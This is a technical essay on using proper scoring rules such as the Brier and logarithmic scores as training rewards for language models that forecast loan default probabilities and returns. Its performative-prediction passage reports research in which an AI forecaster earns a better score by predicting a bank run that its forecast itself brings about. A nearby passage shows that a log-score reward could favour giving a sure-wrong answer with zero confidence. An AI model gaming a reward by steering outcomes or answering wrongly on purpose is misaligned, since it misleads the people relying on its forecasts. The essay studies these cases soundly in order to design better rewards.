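# Proper scoring rules for default probabilities and return forecasts as training rewards

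## Why a single outcome is a poor label for a financial forecast

A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the event and gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Researchers have recently begun using these scores to train language models as forecasters. Lending and investing are natural places to try this because both depend on forecasts and leave long records of outcomes.

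The probability of default, or PD, is the forecast chance that a borrower will default, meaning fail to repay a loan as promised, within a stated period, usually one year. The default rate is the proportion of a group of borrowers who did default, which is known only after the period ends. For an investment such as a share, the forecast is of the return, which is the gain or loss over a period as a percentage of the money invested. A PD is a single number, but a full return forecast is a distribution because a return can take many values.

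Each training example needs a label, which is the answer attached to it. For a past loan, the obvious label is whether the borrower defaulted. In reinforcement learning, a formula computes a reward from the model's answer and the label, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely, aiming for the highest average reward over all the examples. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the standard reward for models that reason through problems as 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. This suits arithmetic, where the right answer is the same every time. But a loan's label depends partly on outcome luck, the part of a result that nobody could have predicted from the information available when the lender decided.

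### A lender that breaks even at 3%

A lender that earns 3 on every loan of 100 that is repaid and loses 97 on every default breaks even at a PD of 3%, because 0.97 × 3 equals 0.03 × 97. Approving a borrower whose true PD is 2% is therefore sound and earns 1 per loan on average, while approving a borrower at 6% is unsound and loses 3. Suppose the lender approves 100 borrowers at each of these two PDs, and exactly the expected number default.

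| 100 approvals | True PD | Repay | Default | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2% | 98 | 2 | +100 |
| Unsound | 6% | 94 | 6 | −300 |

A rule that labels each approval by its result marks 2 of the sound approvals as mistakes and 94 of the unsound ones as successes. The label matches the quality of the decision in 104 of 200 cases, hardly better than a coin flip. Of the 192 approvals labeled successes, 94 (49%) were unsound, compared with 50% of all approvals. So a repayment gives almost no information about whether the lender should have made the loan. A default is more informative, since six of the eight came from unsound approvals, but defaults are rare.

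Using profit as the label instead of success partly fixes this problem. Profit ranks the two groups correctly on average, so a model trained on enough loans would learn to turn down the 6% borrowers. But profit is a noisy label, because the groups differ by an average of 4 per loan, while repayment and default on any one loan differ by 100. The practical question is how many loans the model needs to detect the difference between the groups.

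Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method common in this work, has the model write several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average reward. If the model writes sixteen answers about one borrower with a 6% chance of default, the rewards for all sixteen depend on the same outcome. When the borrower repays, as happens 94 times in 100, training favors every answer that recommended approval over every answer that recommended refusal. The noise from that single outcome averages out only over more borrowers, however many answers the model writes about each one.

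The problem is worse for investments. If yearly returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%, a share with an average return of 6% loses money in about 38 years out of 100, and a share with an average return of -2% makes money in about 46.

### Outcome bias in people

Psychologists call the human version of this error outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on it. In one, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Most of the cases came in pairs that differed only in outcome. In one pair, a man with chest pain has a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients; the operation succeeds in one version, and he dies in the other. Although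 told to rate the thinking behind the decision, the students rated the successful versions 0.70 points higher on average. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and the seven who said no also showed the bias.

Baron and Hershey's experiment with money gambles makes it much harder to defend these ratings by arguing that a death might hint at something the doctor missed. Doctors usually know more than a questionnaire contains, but the forty people in this experiment knew that the chooser had no information beyond theirs and that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble. They rated choices between two options on a scale from −30 to 30, and rated a choice 9.91 points higher when it happened to win than when it lost. Giving up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 received an average rating of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. They also rated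 people who declined a gamble 5.03 points higher when the gamble would have lost than when it would have won.

The last experiment ruled out the possibility that seeing both outcomes side by side had suggested the answer. Each of 111 students read about a classmate who chose twice between an ordinary deck of cards, half of it red, and a deck with an unknown share of red cards. Each red card drawn paid $20 to both the student and the classmate. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching was reasonable after a loss, which suggests that the deck has few red cards, but less reasonable after a win. Yet when both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

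The original samples were small, especially the first. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and preregistered their analysis. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The direction of the bias is clear, but a single scenario is a poor guide to its size elsewhere. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 answered below the midpoint on that question, and they also gave higher ratings after success, averaging 1.71 against 0.96 after failure.

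Outcomes still have value as evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Results over a run of similar decisions are also fair evidence about the probabilities themselves, just as repeated draws from an unknown deck are evidence of which cards it holds. The students were told the 8% probability, so they could ignore the outcome. A lender or a model in training does not know a borrower's true PD and has to estimate it mainly from past borrowers. Training therefore has to draw on many outcomes without treating any single one as the right answer.

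### Three ways to reward the model

A training program can use outcomes in at least three ways:

- Reward the result of the decision. The model approves or declines, buys or sells, and the reward is the profit, or simply 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- Score the stated probability against the outcome. The model states a PD of 2%, and a proper scoring rule compares 0.02 with 1 if the borrower defaulted or 0 if not.
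- Score the stated probability against an estimated probability. The model states a PD of 2%, and the reward shrinks with the distance between that figure and, say, the default rate among similar past borrowers.

Only the last of these methods changes the label. Rewarding the decision and scoring the probability against the outcome both depend on what happened to one borrower. From here on, the decision reward is the baseline against which we test the two ways of scoring a probability.

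Besides depending on luck, the decision reward mixes the forecast with the choice of how to act on it. For this reason, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that investment returns are no substitute for a proper score of the forecast.

Scoring against the outcome at least has the model state a probability in its answer, so the formula can grade it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on prediction-market questions and news headlines, and it matched or beat the accuracy of much larger models of the time. They describe the outcomes as "very noisy (and delayed)". In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to real-world events more broadly. The model sees only what was available before the event and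 is scored once the result is known.

Even a proper score can reward a worse forecast on a single outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis (Levy, 2025), illustrates this with a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, and a proper score rewards that forecast best on average. On any single roll, however, a forecast of 1 scores higher if the die lands on six, and a forecast of 0 scores higher if it doesn't. The same happens with a borrower whose probability of default is 2%. If the borrower repays, a forecast of 0% outscores the correct 2%, and if the borrower defaults, a forecast of 6% does. The correct forecast scores best only over many loans, and how many depends on the score and the probability of default.

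Levy also compared the two kinds of label directly, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treating each answer as a percentage chance. One version of a small model trained with the true number as its label. Another trained with a label drawn at random, 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise, as if an event had either happened or not. A third got a reward only for correct formatting. The share of right answers was 0.75 with the true numbers, about 0.65 with the random outcomes and about 0.675 with formatting alone. The difference between the last two is within the scatter from one set of random draws to the next, so single outcomes seem to have taught the model nothing useful, while true probabilities clearly did.

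This result is striking, but I would not rely on it heavily. The runs used only 512 examples, and the test supplied the exact probability, which no lender has. In an October 2026 note, Levy adds that the GRPO step that divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers harms calibration (the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies), and that this weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

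In practice an estimate has to stand in for the true probability. Levy used prices from the prediction market Polymarket, where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so its price can serve as a probability. After training on 512 Polymarket questions, models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. The training also rewarded closeness to those prices, so the result doesn't show whether the prices were right. In an earlier attempt with real outcomes as labels, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that rewards from outcomes alone may push a model towards quoting the base rate. In lending, such a model would give every borrower the average default probability.

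Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) find in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that scoring against single outcomes makes calibration worse in practice. They instead use a pooled label, a rate estimated from many similar past cases. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which studies models that grade text, trains them to match the distribution of human preferences where that data is available, and falls back on proper scores where each item has only a single yes-or-no judgement.

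*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) studies bets on whether announced takeovers will go through. Its training targets blend the outcome with a probability implied by market prices, on the grounds that outcomes alone encourage overconfident forecasts, especially early in a deal. The weight on the market probability starts at 0.3 on the day of the announcement and falls to zero as the deal nears its end.

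An estimated label can be biased. Xu and colleagues describe choosing market prices over outcomes as trading variance for bias, because an outcome is authoritative but noisy, while a price comes more often but may reflect thin trading, herding or participants' errors. A pooled label can mislead if the pool is badly chosen. If the lender above pools its 2% and 6% borrowers in equal numbers, every borrower gets a label of 4%. Chance hardly affects that figure, but a lender that breaks even at 3% and follows it will reject all the 2% borrowers along with the 6% ones.

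## The Brier and logarithmic scores

Two proper scoring rules are common for yes-or-no events. For a PD, the Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Lower is better, so a training program uses the negative of the Brier score as its reward. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, with a maximum of 0, so the log score can be used directly as a reward. All figures here use natural logarithms. The rewards for a reported PD of 2% are as follows.

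| Outcome | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays | −0.0004 | −0.020 |
| Borrower defaults | −0.9604 | −3.912 |

Both scores date from about 1950. Brier (1950), writing for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast the grading system favored than to work out the weather. He wanted a grade that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way". His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, and its scores are double those of the version now used for yes-or-no events. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952), which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, suggested the logarithmic score as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. Lenders now face the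 same problem as the Weather Bureau. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, list default probabilities on bank loans among the routine uses of probability forecasts, along with climate predictions and patients' chances of responding to treatment.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which became a standard journal article in 2007, gives the modern definition of Brier's requirement. A score is proper if a forecaster who believes the PD is 2% cannot expect a higher reward by reporting any other number. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. The difference matters in lending because a rule that is only proper may give a model no reason to distinguish a 2% borrower from a 6% one. For example, a rule that gives 1 when the outcome forecast as more likely happens and 0 otherwise is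 proper, but it gives the same reward for every report below 50%.

### Why the honest report earns the most

Let p be the true PD and q the reported one. The borrower defaults with probability p, for a Brier score of (1 − q)², and repays with probability 1 − p, for a score of q². The average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

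For the log score, the average reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the average reward has a single peak, at the honest report q = p.

Absolute error, the distance between q and the outcome, is not a proper score. Its average is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q, which rises with q whenever p is below 50%, so the best report is then zero. At a true PD of 2%, the average penalty is 0.0392 for reporting 2% and 0.02 for reporting 0%. A model trained with this penalty would learn to call almost every borrower riskless. Rewarding the model with the probability it gave to what happened, without taking the logarithm, has the same effect, because that reward is 1 minus the absolute error.

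Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that among all powers of the error only the square is proper. With other powers, the report that minimizes the expected penalty can be far from the true PD when that PD is low. For a borrower with a true PD of 2%, that report is 0.04% if the penalty is the error to the power of 1.5, and 12.5% if it is the error cubed.

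### What a wrong report costs

The proof for the Brier score also gives the average cost of a wrong report, which is (q − p)². For the log score, the cost is the average reward at p minus the average reward at q:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. The table gives both penalties for a borrower whose true PD is 1%. Multiplying a score by a positive constant leaves it proper, so the penalties can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

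| Reported PD | Cost under Brier | Cost under log |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.0019 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0031 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.0247 |

Misreporting a PD adds to the expected penalty that the true PD would receive. For a borrower with a true PD of 1%, the Brier score adds the same amount for a report of 0% as for 2%, because both are off by one percentage point. Under the log score, the added penalty is finite for 2% but infinite for 0%, which rules out a default that has a 1% chance of happening. Reporting 5% adds about 20 times as much as reporting 0.1% under Brier, but less than twice as much under log. Overstating the PD by one point adds the same Brier penalty whether the true PD is 1% or 30%, but the added log penalty is about 13 times as large at 1%.

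Both costs come from the same construction. An honest forecaster's average reward, plotted against the true PD, forms a curve. For the Brier score this curve is −p(1 − p), which falls from 0 to −0.25 at a PD of 50% and then returns to 0. The tangent line touches the curve at the reported PD, and its height at the true PD is the forecaster's average reward. Because the curve bends upward everywhere, the line lies below it except where they touch, and the gap at the true PD is the cost of the wrong report. Any curve that bends upward throughout yields a strictly proper score, and apart from technical exceptions every strictly proper score has such a curve. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this result from McCarthy's 1956 version for finitely many outcomes to the general form that Gneiting and Raftery proved. Savage made it part of a theory of subjective probability in 1971.

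An infinite penalty is awkward in training because a single default after a forecast of 0% makes the average reward over the whole batch minus infinity. The usual remedy is clipping, which moves extreme reports to a set limit before the score is computed. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scores as training rewards and clipped every probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the log score could not fall below about −6.9. They note that this also softens the penalty for overconfidence at the low end. For the borrower with a true PD of 1%, reporting 0% instead of 1% then lowers the expected log score by 0.0141 rather than by infinity.

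Clipping also removes any reason to distinguish PDs below the limit. Reports of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0% earn the same reward, so the score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. For a borrower with a true PD of 0.02%, a report of 0.1% earns the same reward as an honest report. A lender to very safe borrowers would need a lower limit, which would allow larger penalties.

### A score as the combined losses of many lenders

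A lender's cut-off is the PD above which it refuses a loan, and it varies with the lender's profit margin. Per unit lent, a lender with cut-off c loses c by refusing a borrower who would have repaid and 1 − c by approving one who defaults. For the lender that breaks even at a PD of 3%, those losses are 0.03 and 0.97.

Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) developed a method that covers both proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions. Buja and colleagues connect the two by describing a proper score as a weighted sum of lenders' losses, with one lender for each cut-off from 0 to 100% and all of them acting on the same reported PD. The weights distinguish one score from another. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof and extends the result from probabilities to estimates of other uncertain quantities.

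Weighting all cut-offs equally gives half the Brier score. Suppose a borrower with a reported PD of 2% defaults. Every lender with a cut-off above 2% has approved the loan, and their losses fall linearly from 0.98 at a cut-off of 2% to 0 at a cut-off of 100%. Plotted against the cut-off, these losses form a triangle with an area of 0.98 × 0.98 / 2 = 0.4802, which is half the Brier score of 0.9604. If the borrower repays, the lenders with cut-offs below 2% have wrongly refused the loan, and their losses form a triangle with an area of 0.0002, which is half the Brier score of 0.0004.

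This gives a more intuitive proof of propriety, because every lender does best on average by acting on the true PD, so no other report can reduce their combined loss. A wrong report harms only the lenders whose cut-offs lie between the true and reported PDs. If the true PD is 1% and the model reports 2%, a lender with a cut-off of 3% still approves the loan, but lenders with cut-offs between 1% and 2% turn away a borrower who was worth accepting.

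For the log score, the weight on cut-off c is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a cut-off of 50%, 34 at 3% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. In a portfolio where all the PDs are low, the important difference from the Brier score is how each score divides its weight among the low cut-offs. The Brier score puts ten times as much weight on the cut-offs between 5% and 10% as on those between 0.5% and 1%, because the range is ten times as wide. The log score gives the two ranges almost equal weight. A model trained with the Brier reward therefore gains most from accurate PDs for the riskier borrowers, while one trained with the log reward gains about as much from accurate PDs around 0.7% as around 7%.

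The profit reward is also a proper score. For the lender that breaks even at 3%, profit equals an amount that depends only on what the borrower does, minus the lender's loss from wrong decisions. This makes profit a score with all its weight on the 3% cut-off. It is not strictly proper, because it gives the same reward for a report of 4% as for one of 40%. The Brier score spreads its weight more widely across cut-offs, and other proper scores fall between the two.

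Buja and colleagues define a family of such scores whose weights follow a beta distribution, a two-parameter curve on the range from 0 to 1. Setting the parameters to 3 and 97 centers the weight on 3%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. As the parameters grow in the same ratio, the peak narrows and the score approaches the profit reward. Buja and colleagues expect this tailoring to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, that cannot fit the true probabilities everywhere, and to help flexible models less.

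### Calibration and resolution

An average score combines two qualities that a lender may want to see separately, calibration and resolution. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 2% of the loans given a PD of 2% go on to default. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate borrowers whose true risks differ. A forecaster can have either quality without the other. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier reports, it rained on 7% of the occasions when the forecast chance was below 20%, and on only half of those when it was 80% or more. The forecasts separated wet days from dry ones, but the high probabilities were much too high.

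Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Despite its name, reliability is a penalty for poor calibration. It is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the default rate among the loans that received it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those default rates and the overall default rate. Uncertainty is the overall default rate times one minus that rate, so it does not depend on the forecasts.

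Suppose a model sorts 1,000 borrowers into two rating grades of 500. It gives grade A a PD of 1%, and 10 borrowers (2%) default. It gives grade B a PD of 8%, and 30 borrowers (6%) default. The overall default rate is 4%.

- Reliability is half of 0.01² plus half of 0.02², or 0.00025.
- Resolution is 0.02² for each grade, or 0.0004.
- Uncertainty is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384.

The Brier score is therefore 0.00025 − 0.0004 + 0.0384 = 0.03825, which matches the average of the 1,000 squared errors.

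Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same terms much more simply. Replacing each forecast with the default rate in its grade, 2% or 6%, lowers the Brier score by 0.00025 to 0.0380, and this reduction is the reliability term. Giving every borrower the overall rate of 4% instead produces a score of 0.0384, and the difference of 0.0004 between these two scores is the resolution.

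A forecast of 4% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Its score of 0.0384 is only slightly worse than the model's 0.03825, although a lender with a cut-off of 3% would make money using the model and none using the constant forecast. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can assess borrowers. Schervish also objects that calibration is a long-run property, so it cannot show which forecaster is better now, whereas a scoring rule can compare two forecasters on any finite record.

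Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score splits in the same way into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and that a better-informed forecaster gains resolution. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* gives the terms for the log score. With the log score's sign reversed so that lower is better, the two grades have a reliability of 0.0034, a resolution of 0.0054 and an uncertainty of 0.1679, for a total score of 0.1659.

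A language model may write a slightly different PD for every borrower. The default rate for each forecast value is then 0 or 1, and the formula counts the entire score as a failure of calibration. Analysts therefore group similar forecasts into bins, but Siegert points out that the three terms then no longer add up to the score of the original forecasts. Analysts can avoid this by fitting a smooth correction, for example by logistic regression, and measuring how much it improves the score. Siegert also warns that the long-run average is often a poor benchmark when outcomes have trends or persist from one period to the next. For loans, a better benchmark would at least use last year's default rate.

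Because uncertainty makes up most of the score, raw scores from different portfolios are not comparable. Forecasting the base rate for every borrower gives a Brier score of 0.0099 where 1% default and 0.16 where 20% do. Meteorologists address this with skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a benchmark as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The benchmark usually depends on the same outcomes as the forecasts, so a forecaster can gain by reporting probabilities that differ from its beliefs. Murphy showed that for the Brier score this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Skill scores are therefore fine for summarizing a large test but risky as a reward in small batches.

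### Which score suits rare defaults

The strongest practical argument for the log score is that ratios matter when risks are small. A borrower with a PD of 1% defaults ten times as often as one with a PD of 0.1%, and a lender should charge them different interest rates. Suppose half a portfolio has each PD and a model reports the average, 0.55%, for everyone. Its Brier score is only about 0.4% worse than that of a model that reports each borrower's true PD, while its average log penalty is about 7% worse. On a limited number of loans, the log score's advantage is much smaller than these percentages suggest, because each default also moves the log score much more than the Brier score.

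Bernardo argued in 1979 that a forecaster's score should depend only on the probability given to what actually happened, and showed that under mild conditions the log score is the only proper score of that kind. Gneiting and Raftery consider the premise debatable, since weather researchers often want to give credit for a near miss. Bernardo's argument doesn't favor the log score for defaults, because with only two outcomes the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every score meets his condition. Winkler found that only a logarithmic payoff can both keep an assessor honest and evaluate the assessor. That is a good reason to use the log score when choosing between two finished models, but a training reward only needs to encourage honest forecasts.

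Supporters of the Brier score object to how much the log score depends on the most extreme forecasts. Buja and colleagues argue that a model trying to do well at both ends of the probability range can end up doing badly at both. This argument applies mainly to simple models, which must trade accuracy in one part of the range for accuracy in another, and less to a large language model that can state any PD for any borrower.

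Another possible advantage of the Brier score is symmetry. It penalizes reporting 2% when the truth is 1% as much as reporting 1% when the truth is 2%. Savage showed that if this holds for every pair of probabilities, the penalty must be proportional to the squared difference. Under the log score, the penalties for these two errors are 0.0031 and 0.0039. Symmetry may not be desirable in lending, because a lender that underestimates risk loses its capital, while one that overestimates it loses only some business. Winkler has called for asymmetric scores in some settings.

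The Brier score is also bounded, which matters when the reward depends on more than the forecast. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model answers a question and states its confidence. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If an answer has an even chance of being right and the model states 50% confidence, the average reward is 0.25. With the log score in place of the Brier score, the average would be −0.19, and the model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. A reward for a PD alone doesn't create this incentive, because the model cannot affect whether the borrower defaults.

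Experiments have not settled which score is better to train on for rare events. Turtel and colleagues trained one model on each score, and each model did best on the score it was trained on. But 27% of the events in their training questions happened, far more than the share of borrowers who default in most portfolios.

For a lender with a known cut-off, both the Brier and logarithmic scores can rank two models in the wrong order. The two grades in the earlier example have default rates of 2% and 6%. One model reports 1% and 8%, as before, and another reports 3.5% and 4.5%. The models have the same resolution and uncertainty, so their scores differ only in the reliability term.

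| | Reports 1% and 8% | Reports 3.5% and 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, Brier | 0.00025 | 0.000225 |
| Reliability, log | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |
| Reliability, beta weights centered on 3% | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |
| Profit on 1,000 applicants at a 3% cut-off | 500 | 0 |

The Brier and log scores both slightly favor the model whose reports lead the lender to refuse everyone. The beta score with parameters 3 and 97 favors the more profitable model, because most of its weight is on the cut-offs where the other model goes wrong. But it has almost no weight above 10%, so it would do little to stop a model from reporting 15% for a borrower whose true PD is 30%. That error would be harmless to a lender that refuses borrowers at either PD, but costly to one that accepts risky borrowers at higher interest rates and needs the PD to set those rates.

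## How much luck a score removes, and how much it leaves

The case for scoring forecasts is that luck averages out. Over enough loans, a forecaster that reports the true PDs should end up with a better average score than one that doesn't, whoever happens to default. This conclusion depends on five premises:

- The honest report has the best average score.
- Each outcome is a draw from the probability that the model is meant to learn.
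- There are many cases.
- The cases are independent.
- The forecast affects neither the outcomes nor which of them the lender sees.

More data brings the model closer to the true probability if the score is proper, but closer to a wrong answer if the score is improper, as absolute error is. The lender can use that true probability if the training data come from the same distribution as the loans it will assess. If the loan files include notes added after borrowers missed payments, or date from a period of looser lending, a proper score still rewards honest forecasts, but the model learns default probabilities that don't apply to the lender's new loans.

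The standard error of an average score falls with the square root of the number of cases, so scoring a hundred times as many loans cuts it to a tenth. This rate normally requires independent cases, but Lai and colleagues show that it is enough for each outcome's true probability to be conditional on everything that came before it, including earlier outcomes. Loans made in the same year can fail even this weaker condition, because one recession may push many of them into default together.

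Proper scoring rules make honest forecasting optimal on the assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when they do. In its example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a run on a bank, and readers see it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for the readers' response, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each make the probability of a run exactly equal to the forecast. But a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score. It makes a run 94.6% likely, for an average penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%, so the forecaster scores better by making a run nearly certain than by forecasting accurately.

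For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scores that keep the best report close to honest, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. They prove that no score can guarantee this when there are more than two possible outcomes, as in most return forecasts. Training on past loans avoids the problem because no borrower or lender acted on the model's forecast, so it couldn't affect repayment. Once a lender uses the model to set interest rates, the forecast can affect repayment, since a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. If the lender refuses a borrower, it never sees whether that borrower would have repaid.

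### How many loans it takes

Even when all five premises hold, each scored outcome is still mostly noise. Suppose the true PD is 1%, and one forecaster reports 1% for every borrower while another reports 2%. The gap between their Brier scores on a single loan, counted in favor of the honest forecaster, is

- 0.02² − 0.01² = 0.0003 if the borrower repays
- 0.98² − 0.99² = −0.0197 if the borrower defaults.

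The average gap is 0.99 × 0.0003 − 0.01 × 0.0197 = 0.0001. The gap's two possible values are 0.02 apart, so its standard deviation on one loan is 0.02 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.00199, about 20 times the average.

Over n independent loans, the standard error of the average gap is 0.00199/√n. A one-sided 5% test finds the honest forecaster better when the average gap is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. This gives

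√n = 2.487 × 0.00199 / 0.0001 = 49.5,

or about 2,450 loans, of which about 25 default. This is slightly optimistic. The two forecasters would be equally good if the true PD were 1.5%, and the scores would then be more spread out. Allowing for this raises the number to about 3,200.

Under the log score, the gap is 0.0102 for a repayment and −0.693 for a default. The average is 0.00312 and the standard deviation 0.0700, so the same calculation gives about 3,110 loans. The log score needs more loans here because of its break-even point. When two forecasters each give a fixed PD, any score comparing them depends only on how many borrowers default, and the higher forecast comes out ahead once the default rate passes some threshold t. For reports of 1% and 2%, that threshold is 1.5% under the Brier score and 1.44% under the log score. The number of loans needed is

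n = 6.18 × p(1 − p) / (t − p)²,

where 6.18 is the square of 2.487 before rounding. The closer the threshold is to the true PD, the more loans the test needs.

The same formula works for profit, which is a proper score with all its weight on one cut-off, as the previous section showed. For the lender that breaks even at 3%, t is 3% whenever one report leads to approval and the other to refusal. The table shows roughly how many loans are needed to tell the true PD from a wrong report.

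| True PD | Wrong report | Brier | Log | Profit at a 3% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 24,700 | 31,500 | no number is enough |
| 1% | 2% | 2,450 | 3,110 | no number is enough |
| 2% | 1% | 4,850 | 3,910 | no number is enough |
| 2% | 6% | 300 | 440 | 1,210 |
| 6% | 2% | 870 | 630 | 390 |

Profit is sometimes less noisy than a proper score. When the true PD is 6% and the model reports 2%, detecting the error takes fewer than half as many loans with profit as with the Brier score. The Brier and log scores have the clearest advantage in the first three rows, where both reports lead to the same decision and profit can never distinguish them. The log score takes fewer loans than the Brier score to detect a reported PD that is too low, and more to detect one that is too high. Detecting a doubled PD takes about 25 defaults whether the true PD is 1% or 0.1%, so it takes ten times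 as many loans in the safer portfolio.

The noise is also lopsided, because a PD that is too low scores better than the correct one whenever a borrower repays, and worse only in the rare case of a default. A training batch of 64 loans, each with a PD of 1%, contains no defaults about 53% of the time. These batches push the reported PDs down, and the occasional batch with a default pushes them up much harder.

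Lai and colleagues prove that even when borrowers have different PDs, as in real portfolios, the gap between two forecasters' average scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in their distance from the true probabilities. The estimate's standard error depends on p(1 − p) for each borrower, where p is the true PD, which the lender doesn't know. Assuming the largest possible value, 1/4, is safe but greatly overstates the noise at low PDs. In the example with reports of 1% and 2%, it would raise the number of loans required from 2,450 to about 61,800. Lai and colleagues instead sort borrowers into risk buckets, treat the true PDs within each bucket as equal, and use each bucket's default rate to estimate the noise.

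### Replacing the outcome with a pooled rate

A bucket's default rate can also serve as the label. To see what this changes, take the Brier penalty (q − y)², where q is the reported PD and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. Training changes q according to the slope of the penalty, which is

2(q − y).

Since y averages p, the slope averages 2(q − p). If the label is p itself, the slope is 2(q − p) every time, which has the same average effect on the forecast without the noise from the outcome.

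For a borrower with a true PD of 1% and a reported PD of 2%, the slope computed from a single outcome is 0.04 after a repayment and −1.96 after a default. It averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.199. With the true PD as the label, the slope is always 0.02.

GRPO uses differences between the rewards of several answers instead of this slope. Those differences are also linear in the outcome y, so replacing y with the known probability p preserves their averages. The same holds for the log score. Dividing the rewards by their spread breaks this, because the spread also changes with the outcome. Absolute error is improper when scored against single outcomes, but it would work against a known probability, because the distance between the forecast q and p is smallest when they are equal.

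Researchers have studied the same substitution in knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits Menon and colleagues with observing that training on true class probabilities has less variance than training on single labels. In practice the student trains on the teacher's estimates of those probabilities, and a teacher that classifies more accurately can still be worse for the student if its estimates are poorer. A lending equivalent would be a rating system that ranks borrowers well but doubles every PD. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) also describes distillation as reducing variance in exchange for bias.

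A pooled label also adds less information than it may seem to. Suppose a pool has m borrowers and a default rate of r, and the model reports the same q for all of them. The total Brier penalty against their individual outcomes is

m(q − r)² + m r(1 − r).

This score is smallest when the forecast q equals the pool's observed default rate r, so training on the individual outcomes would eventually lead to the same forecast as training on the pooled label, but less steadily. If the pool has 1,000 borrowers with a true PD of 1%, r has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Training on the pooled label teaches the model to match r, including any error in it, and further training on the same label makes the model reproduce that error more exactly.

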